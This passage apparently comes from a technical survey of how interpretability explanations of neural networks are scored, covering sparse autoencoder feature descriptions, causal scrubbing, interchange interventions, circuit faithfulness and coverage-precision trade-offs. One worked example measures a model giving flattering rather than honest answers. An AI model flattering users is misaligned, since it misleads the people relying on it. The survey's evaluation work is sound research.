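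The mix of passages matters too. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate each feature and 50 that do not, but most features are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a description gives the right answer for 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 90% of those that do not, and the feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the description will match 9 of the 10 that activate the feature, but also 99 of the 990 that do not. Only about 8% of the passages it matches will activate the feature.

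A scorer can also do well without using the description. Neuronpedia's active examples are windows of 17 tokens, cut so that the feature's strongest activation is usually on the ninth. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the description, is 97.9% accurate. Because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to guess one setting. But a rule based only on the number of marks doesn't depend on that setting, and it is still 96.9% accurate.

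This doesn't show that the language models took the shortcut, and they rarely followed the position of the mark in the few test items where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also tested passages cut at random points, where position provides almost no information. On these passages, a commercial model's predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. So the descriptions do contain information. A fair score would compare real descriptions with shuffled ones on the same passages, as Chen did.

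### Features from networks that have learned nothing

As a different control, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Some of the random versions were the models before training, and others had random parameters matched to the mean and variance of the trained ones. One might expect a good description score to separate the trained networks from the random ones.

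For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, with 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly. The test can detect meaningless features, because scores fell close to guessing when the researchers fed the trained network new random numbers at every token, so that no word had a stable representation.

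However, Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which description scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, which fits their own results for small models. In a study on chess, autoencoders also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because most words are rare and each already has a meaning. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to one word each, and these are easy to describe.

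Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. Features from the random networks tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens in every layer, while features from the trained networks were active on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate for a feature in a random network. Their result therefore shows that a high average score is not evidence that training produced the features or that the network does anything interesting with them. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks.

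*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gave a similar warning earlier. It scored directions in the parameters of a small Pythia model by whether the words linked to each direction formed a coherent group. Most scored no better than directions from random matrices, but a minority scored far higher.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, each feature's decoder vector had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The features scored 0.88 on the detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

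The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detection test depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and in this version the encoder was still trained. The limit on the decoder is also loose. A pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to it, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. With the encoder fixed at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This is a clear drop, though it is still surprising that random features score so well.

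### From parts to the whole

Researchers often average the scores of individual features and treat the result as a score for the autoencoder, or even for the network. A plain average gives every feature equal weight, although some are far more active than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures a feature's dominance, its share of the total feature activity on an input. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the ten features that were active most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity, and in some cases more than 30%. The dominant features were also harder to interpret than the rest and more often near-duplicates.

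If 9,990 features score 0.9 and the ten dominant ones score 0.6, the plain average is 0.90. Weighting by activity lowers it to 0.88 if the dominant features supply 7.8% of total activity and to 0.81 if they supply 30%. So weighting may matter little for a typical autoencoder but a lot for some.

An average over features also leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One of Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary autoencoders accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations. The other 15% belongs to no feature, so it can't lower the average, however hard it is to understand. Scores for individual neurons can also leave things out. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses a new activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. One hypothesis is that the change creates two tiers of features. Those that line up with neurons are easy to see, while the others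 remain in the network but have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present. If so, evaluators who look at neurons one by one would report an improvement and miss the hidden features.

Selective reporting can raise the average further. If half the features score 0.9 and half score 0.6, the true average is 0.75, but a paper that discards the low-scoring half as noise can report 0.9. Hand-picked examples are even less informative. Korznikov and colleagues could pick out features with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" even from their partly random autoencoders.

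The same problem arises when researchers search a dictionary for the feature that best detects a concept, such as positive sentiment. On a set of such tasks, the best features from the autoencoder with a random encoder were 65% accurate, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Scoring a random sample of features, with its size and any exclusions stated, avoids this selection.

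Even a complete and fairly weighted average would not measure how the parts work together. Every test in the depth-12 decision tree might be as clear as "is the applicant over 40?" and get a perfect score, but the tree as a whole would be no easier to understand. Rearranging the tests would give a different model with the same average. Claflin makes a related criticism in *Feature Integration Spaces*, arguing that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present, and that standard autoencoders miss how they combine.

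A description of a single part usually covers what activates it, not what it does to the rest of the network. Chen cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that a neuron's description can score well in simulation and still miss the neuron's causal role. Finding out what a part does requires an intervention, such as ablating it and checking whether the network's outputs change as expected from the description.

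## How much of a network's behaviour does an account of its internals reproduce?

Researchers can test an account of what part of a network does by removing that part and putting back only what the account describes. If the account is good, the network should recover most of its performance. Researchers test accounts of many parts working together in the same way. These tests are more direct evidence of interpretability than predictions of outputs are, because they intervene on the network's structure.

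### Loss recovered

Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered is the share of the lost performance that an explanation restores:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

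Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0. A researcher sets all the activations of one layer to zero, and the loss rises to 7.0. She then replaces the layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the loss falls to 2.5. The reconstruction has recovered (7.0 − 2.5)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 90%, of the loss.

A layer can be ablated by setting its activations to zero, but Barez and colleagues also list replacing them with their averages or with random noise that has the same statistics as the layer. Each method may give a different ablated loss, which would change the score even though the reconstruction stays the same.

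| Loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 12.0 | 95% |
| 7.0 | 90% |
| 3.0 | 50% |
| 2.4 | −25% |

A destructive ablation therefore makes every explanation look good. The score in the last row is negative because the reconstruction raises the loss more than the ablation does. Barez and colleagues suggest a version of the score that stays between 0 and 1, but this wouldn't settle which ablation to use. Reporting the three losses as well is more informative. In the example, the loss rose by 0.5, so the model gives the right token, on (geometric) average, about 61% of the probability it gave before.

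A more basic objection is that an exact copy of the layer would recover 100% of the loss and explain nothing. An autoencoder with enough active features could come close to this by simply passing the activations through. The measure should therefore also take account of the explanation's size. Researchers can plot loss recovered against the number of active features, or compare the sizes of explanations at the same loss, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits. Both methods count a copy's size against it, but a smaller explanation isn't always easier to understand.

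### Causal scrubbing

Loss recovered tests a reconstruction of activations, but many accounts of a network are claims about what its parts compute. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a way to test such claims. The method starts from the idea that any hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a part only detects whether a number is greater than 3, for example, its activation for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows and measures how much the loss rises.

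In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number, and part D combines them to represent whether either is. The hypothesis treats the third number as irrelevant, along with a part C that also feeds into D. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test might go as follows:

1. D should represent "yes", so draw another input at random for which the answer is also yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
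2. For (8, 0, 4), A should represent "yes" and B should represent "no". Draw an input for A whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and one for B whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5).
3. Scramble whatever should not matter. C gets its activation from a random input. A still receives the 4 and B still receives the 2, but their other numbers come from random inputs too.
4. Compute D from these activations, run the rest of the network, and compare the output with the right answer for the original input, (5, 6, 7).

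Repeating this for many inputs gives an average loss for the scrubbed network. If the hypothesis is right, this average should be close to the original network's loss, even though each run combines pieces of several unrelated inputs.

Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with activations from other inputs, because replacing them with zeros or averages can test the wrong claim. Calling a part unimportant normally means that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. The network could still fail if such a part always produced zero, since later parts may rely on its usual range of values. An average may be a value the network has never had to handle, such as 5 for a neuron that is always at 0 or 10. An activation from a random input is a normal value that carries no information about the current input.

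Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, three attention heads supply the important information. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers then added claims about how the heads do this. They scored the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss when the right answers are shuffled among the strings. It scored 88% with the added claims about the first two heads, 84% with those about the third, and 72% with both.

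The 72% overstates how well the hypothesis does, because its zero point is the loss of 4.30 from shuffling the answers. That loss is high because the network is very confident and shuffling makes it often wrong. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. With that loss as the zero point, the same hypothesis would score about −113%. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So the hypothesis captures something about how the network works, but the scrubbed network is far too confident when it is wrong.

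The method also helped Redwood Research improve a hypothesis about how induction heads work in a two-layer model. These heads help the model continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". The initial, simple version of the hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information by additional routes, which raised the score to 86%.

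However, scores for different hypotheses aren't directly comparable. A hypothesis that allows no swaps scores 100% automatically, as the exact copy of a layer does. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and will usually score lower, so the 72% for the full account of the parentheses network doesn't mean it is worse than the vaguer accounts that scored 84% and 88%.

An incorrect hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the network detects. A hypothesis can even score higher by leaving something out. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only reduce performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them may seem to explain all of the network's performance. Redwood Research suggests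 letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way lowers its score most. This would expose such omissions, as long as the adversary can find them.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same after swaps that should not matter. Interchange interventions also make swaps that should matter and check that the output changes as predicted. They are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network.

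Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher thinks that it adds $a$ and $b$ first and stores the result in a particular group of neurons. In her causal model, $S=a+b$ and the output is $S+c$. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), where $S$ is 9. She then runs the first input again, but sets that group of neurons to the activations they had for the second. According to her model, the output should now be 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output.

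An output of 12 is stronger evidence than an unchanged output would be, because most ways of damaging a network would not produce exactly 12. But the researcher needs a causal model and a group of neurons to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess about which neurons correspond to which part of the causal model can hide a structure that is really there. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a later method, Distributed Alignment Search, that uses gradient descent to find where a variable might be, including in patterns spread across many neurons, though the researcher still has to propose the causal model.

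Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one algorithm can pass the test for a given network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is true and then rule out both, while another could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to test every set of neurons. Two different candidate algorithms each achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 at several locations in the network.

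Starting with circuits instead of algorithms gave similar results. Many different sub-networks computed XOR without error, and each allowed more than one consistent interpretation of its neurons. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an account is the only one that fits, even when researchers have tested every possibility.

XOR may be an unusually weak test. It has only four inputs, so there are 16 ways to pair an input with the source input for a swap. A task with more inputs would allow more tests and could rule out more accounts, but a larger network would also have more places where accounts might be found. Méloux and colleagues chose a tiny network because they could enumerate the possibilities. Their result proves that the criteria can fail to pick out a single account, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

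Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One possible answer is that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, which several may do equally well. This is reasonable when the rival explanations agree about the effects of every change someone might make to the network. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which calculation the network performs. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and combining several kinds of evidence.

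Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from describing networks at different levels of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though the parts implementing it changed. In such cases, an account of the algorithm may be reliable even if an account of the individual parts is not. This doesn't resolve the XOR example, where the algorithms differed.

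Another objection is that the map from activations to the causal model's variables can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Suppose a layer of the addition network only stores copies of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network adds them later. If any map is allowed, the researcher can define the layer's "$S$" as the sum of the stored $a$ and $b$. To set $S$ to 9 while keeping $c$ at 3, she gives the layer the activations for (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. Her hypothesis passes, although the addition that produced $S$ took place in her map rather than in the layer.

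In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this objection. Under certain assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task using models with random parameters.

The usual response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This makes the test harder to pass, but its result depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a correct account may fail the test. Another safeguard is to search for a map of the same type in a network with random parameters. If that network scores nearly as well, most of the score probably comes from the map.

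### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many researchers look for a circuit first and then ask what algorithm it implements. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on this task is 79.7%.

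Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. "Name-mover" heads produce the right name, for example, while "S-inhibition" heads suppress the name of the subject. To test the circuit, they replace the activations of everything outside it with averages. They judge it by three criteria, which use a score $F$ for how strongly, on average, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. If $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit, the criteria are:

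- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model remain alike when the same parts are removed from both, so $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every part $v$ matters in some situation, so there is a set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

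Completeness is necessary because networks often contain backups. Suppose heads A and B can each do a task alone, so $F$ is 3 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. A circuit with only A is faithful because it scores 3, the same as the model. But removing A reduces the circuit's score to 0, while the model still scores 3 because it has B. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and someone relying on it would wrongly expect removing A to stop the behaviour.

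Backups also explain why the minimality test removes other parts first. If the circuit contains both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing, so A looks unnecessary. Once B is gone, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 0, which shows that A contributes. A head doesn't belong in the circuit if removing it never changes the score, whatever else is missing.

Researchers can rarely test completeness fully. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) subsets, so they have to test a sample or search for the subsets that produce the largest mismatch. Even if they find no large mismatch, one may exist.

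Wang and colleagues say that the three criteria support their account but also reveal gaps in it. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, seems to have revealed more gaps. In a later comment, one of the method's developers described its results for this circuit as "mediocre". The two verdicts are compatible because Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score tests whether the right heads are present, while causal scrubbing can also test claims about what information each head uses.

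Published circuits are not always minimal either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which statistically tests several of them, reports that removing 20% of the edges from two circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Automatic searches for small circuits can instead produce circuits that leave out too much. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one search method found circuits for the indirect-object task that used 5% of GPT-2's edges. When tested on the same type of prompt used to find them, a circuit for sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07, and one for three people had −0.85. A perfect match normally scores 1, so these circuits reproduced little of the behaviour.

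The effect of removing a part is also harder to measure than the formulas suggest. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A small effect may therefore mean that the head did little or that later parts compensated. Hu and colleagues also distinguish between causal relevance and causal role. If performance falls without a head, the head matters, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same fall. To choose between them, a researcher needs an intervention for which the accounts predict different results.

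### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a different kind of account, the attribution graph, which traces how a language model produces its output for a single prompt. The graph is built from a replacement model, in which sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, replace the neurons in the feed-forward layers. The features do not reproduce these layers exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes that make up the difference. With the error nodes included, the graph always gives the original output, so a matching output is not evidence that the features explain anything.

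Two scores measure how much the account relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, with no contribution from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from features or the prompt instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.

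In a very small graph, the output might receive 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature receives 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.75}{1+0.8}\approx78\%.$$

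The gap between the scores widens as the chain of features gets longer. If a chain has ten steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Completeness is therefore better for judging how well the graph accounts for a typical step, and the replacement score is better for judging how much of the whole route from prompt to output the graph accounts for.

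A graph can score high on both measures and still misrepresent the original model, because its features may produce the right activations through a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues say that circuits built from such features need a separate check of how well the replacement matches the original. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so neither score measures whether anyone can explain why an attention head moved information from one word rather than another.

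### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers use incompatible scores, select favourable examples and often omit simple baselines. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions and argue that doing well on one is not enough.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects of the parts? | Correlation between the two |
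| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Loss recovered |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without the parts, or with only the parts |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

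Most of the formulas start from an intervention effect. If $P(x)$ is the network's performance on an input $x$, and $P_{-S}(x)$ is its performance after a researcher replaces the activations of a set of parts $S$, the effect is

$$s(S,x)=P(x)-P_{-S}(x).$$

To measure attribution faithfulness, one compares this effect, $s(S,x)$, with the importance $a(S,x)$ that the method assigned to the parts. A high correlation shows that the method ranks inputs roughly by their effect, but the correlation can be perfect even if every score is ten times too large. Barez and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the average absolute error, $|a(S,x)-s(S,x)|$.

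Another score measures how much of a difference in behaviour can be reproduced by changing only the activations of the parts in $S$. Suppose a measure of flattery is 0.1 on prompts that produce honest answers and 0.9 on prompts that produce flattering ones. If the measure on the honest prompts rises to 0.7 when $S$ is given its activations from the flattering prompts, the change has recovered (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference. Like loss recovered, this score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes erratic when the two kinds of prompt give nearly the same result.

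Under completeness, Barez and colleagues include behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which the parts have a meaningful effect, and unexplained variance:

$$\text{unexplained variance}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is their average. Unlike loss recovered, this treats all variation in the activations alike, whether or not the network makes use of it. A reconstruction can miss very little of the variance and still lose a small signal on which the output depends.

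The stability scores cover random seeds, settings and wording. For settings, one takes the difference between the highest and lowest results and divides it by the average. For wording, one measures the effect of the same parts on several paraphrases of a prompt and computes

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

If the effects on two paraphrases are 2 and 4, their variance is 1 and the average of their squares is 10, so the stability score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the effects are 3 and −3, the score is 0. High stability makes a finding easier to reproduce, but the finding can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

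For causal validity, let $\bar P$ be the network's average performance on the behaviour, $\bar P_{-S}$ its performance without the parts, and $\bar P_{S}$ its performance with only the parts. Then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\bar P_{-S}}{\bar P},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{\bar P_{S}}{\bar P}.$$

These formulas can mislead when performance is measured by accuracy, because guesses are sometimes right. Suppose a network answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and falls to 50% when a researcher ablates a circuit. The network now does no better than guessing, yet the circuit's necessity is only 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. A set of useless parts would likewise have a sufficiency of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from every figure would correct both scores. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, which would expose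 at least the second problem, because the random sets would also score about 0.625.

Specificity is the size of the parts' effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of their effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers performance by 0.6 on the target and by 0.1 on each of two controls, specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With 20 controls and an effect of 0.05 on each, it drops to 0.375, even though each side effect is smaller. Specificity scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same controls.

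The human tests include simulatability experiments and a variant in which people try to repair the model's errors with and without the explanation. Another test measures how much people agree about what an explanation means. Unlike loss recovered, all these scores depend on the observer.

Barez and colleagues don't claim that their formulas are the only correct ones, and they accept that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. They also say that computing all five kinds of score could take too many resources in large studies. If a study has to omit some scores, the choice should depend on what it claims. Showing that a circuit performs a task requires tests of necessity and sufficiency, while showing that an explanation helps engineers find errors requires evidence from engineers.

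## How should a score treat understanding that holds only for some inputs?

Most of the scores described so far average over a set of inputs. An average can hide that an explanation is reliable on most inputs and useless on the rest, or reliable only on the kind of input researchers tested. Such an explanation may still be valuable if people know where it applies, so a score has to measure separately how many inputs the explanation is meant to cover and how often it is right on them.

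### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of inputs an explanation is meant to apply to. Precision is the share of those inputs on which it correctly predicts the model's output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) bases the Anchor method, used in several of the experiments above, on these two quantities. An anchor is a rule that nearly determines the model's output, regardless of the rest of the input. For a model that classifies film reviews, the anchor for "This movie is not bad" might be "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is positive".

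Let $x$ be the input to be explained, $D$ a distribution of altered versions of $x$, and $A(z)=1$ if the rule $A$ applies to the input $z$. Then

$$\text{precision}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\left[f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\right],\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\left[A(z)=1\right].$$

A rule that applies to $x$ is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Their algorithm estimates precision by sampling and searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably meet the threshold. Without the coverage criterion, a rule that listed every detail of $x$ would count as a success, because it has perfect precision even though it applies to almost no other input.

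Some anchors cover almost no inputs beyond the one they explain. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have changed the output. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and schooling. A reader can tell from it that the case was borderline, but can learn very little about how the model treats anyone else.

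Altered inputs may differ from real ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on real records. They used three datasets (incomes, re-arrests and loans), with three types of model for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to the target or above it, but average coverage was only 1.1% to 28.6%. Several narrow rules together can cover much more. For one re-arrest model, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

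Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 26 students to predict models' outputs on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Coverage here is the share of cases on which the students made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Incomes: precision | Incomes: coverage | Re-arrests: precision | Re-arrests: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
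| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME predicted 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while students with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Which group did better depends on how heavily the score penalizes mistakes. If a correct prediction earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, the anchor group scores higher when a wrong prediction loses more than about 0.63 points.

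Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors consistently give high precision. But LIME did better on both precision and coverage after two explanations of the income model, and after one explanation of the re-arrest model it matched the anchor's precision with more than twice the coverage. Presumably only about 13 students contributed to each row for each dataset, so small differences mean little. The clearer advantage of anchors is that their precision varied less, from 87% to 100%, compared with 68% to 98% for LIME. This makes sense because an anchor specifies when it applies, whereas people have to guess which other inputs a LIME explanation covers.

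### Why one average is not enough

Suppose three loan officers each predict 77% of a model's decisions correctly. Ana understands how the model treats salaried applicants, who make up 60% of the total. She is right about 95% of them and guesses the rest, so her average is

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77.$$

Ben is right 77% of the time about every kind of applicant. Carol is always right about the 20% of applicants who have defaulted before, and is right 71.25% of the time about the others. Suppose the bank lets each officer answer only for the applicants they are surest about. The table shows how precise their answers are at each level of coverage.

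| Coverage | Ana | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 77% | 100% |
| 60% | 95% | 77% | 81% |
| 80% | 84% | 77% | 78% |
| 100% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

An ordinary accuracy score covers only the last row, where the officers look identical. If the bank needs predictions to be at least 90% accurate, it can rely on Ana for salaried applicants and Carol for applicants who have defaulted, but it can't rely on Ben for anyone.

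Plotting precision against coverage shows these differences, but reducing each curve to one number hides some of them. The areas under the three curves are about 0.91 for Ana, 0.77 for Ben and 0.86 for Carol, which puts Ana first. Carol would still be the better choice for someone who can't accept any mistakes and needs answers for only a fifth of applicants. Precision at a given coverage also hides differences, because it is an average. Ana could answer for 67.5% of applicants and be 90% accurate overall while guessing about the last 7.5%.

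Ana's advantage also depends on knowing which applicants she understands. If she couldn't tell them apart from the others, she couldn't choose the easier cases, and her curve would be as flat as Ben's. An explanation's coverage is therefore useful only if the observer can check whether a new input falls within it before seeing the model's output.

### Internal accounts that hold for some inputs

Behavioural coverage, one of the completeness scores that Barez and colleagues propose, applies the idea of coverage to a set of parts $S$ inside a network:

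$$\text{coverage}(S,B)=\Pr_{x\sim B}\left[\,|s(S,x)|\ge\tau\,\right],$$

where $B$ is the set of prompts used to study the behaviour, $s(S,x)$ is the intervention effect from the previous section, and $\tau$ is the smallest effect that counts as meaningful. Suppose that ablating a circuit changes performance by 0.5 on 40 prompts out of 100, by 0.1 on another 30 and by nothing on the rest. Coverage is 40% if $\tau$ is 0.2, but 70% if $\tau$ is 0.05.

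This formula measures where the parts matter, whereas the coverage of an anchor measures where an explanation claims to hold. Ablating a part on which the whole network depends could give a coverage of 100% even if nobody knew what the part did. The formula also ignores the direction of the effect, so it counts prompts on which the circuit does harm as well as those on which it helps. It therefore needs a counterpart to precision, such as the share of covered prompts on which the account of the parts correctly predicts the effect. Barez and colleagues note that published work may omit coverage statistics, and they recommend examining the prompts that the identified parts don't account for.

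Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use different causal models for different inputs. They ask what to conclude if 70% of interchange interventions (the swaps of activations described in the previous section) give the result that a causal model predicts. The causal model might be mostly right, misleading as an account of the whole network, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others.

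Their first test case is GPT-2 small, trained further until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The early layers store the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the network has combined them into a total. In the layers between, the only causal model that fits every input is what Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, which specifies only that the layer holds enough information to produce the answer. More specific hypotheses, such as that a layer has already added the first two numbers, pass only some of the swaps.

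One approach defines the strength of an account as the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial causal model. Strength is thus similar to coverage, and interchange intervention accuracy to precision. To build an account, the method first tests swaps between every pair of inputs for each causal model. It then searches for the largest group of inputs on which some causal model reaches the required accuracy, assigns the group to that model, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

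The second test case is a set of 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect accuracy at layer 10, each causal model in one comparison covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every causal model, alone or in combination, covered all the inputs. A coverage figure such as 88% is therefore incomplete without the accuracy required.

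Combining causal models also makes the test easier. The search counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, so dividing 48 inputs into two groups of 24 cuts the pairs from 1,128 to 552. A group with a single input would pass automatically. The search also chooses the groups based on which swaps succeed, so a group may be just a list of inputs that worked. To be useful in Ana's sense, the account would need a rule that identifies the group in advance, such as "expressions that begin with 'not'", and that rule would have to hold on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

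The earlier *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) took a stricter approach. It studied networks that compare two sentences and searched for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed the swaps in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap prevents two examples from appearing in the same set.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

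An explanation can also lose precision when the inputs change. Researchers often study a network by simplifying it, then measure the simplified version's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether high fidelity on familiar inputs carries over to new ones.

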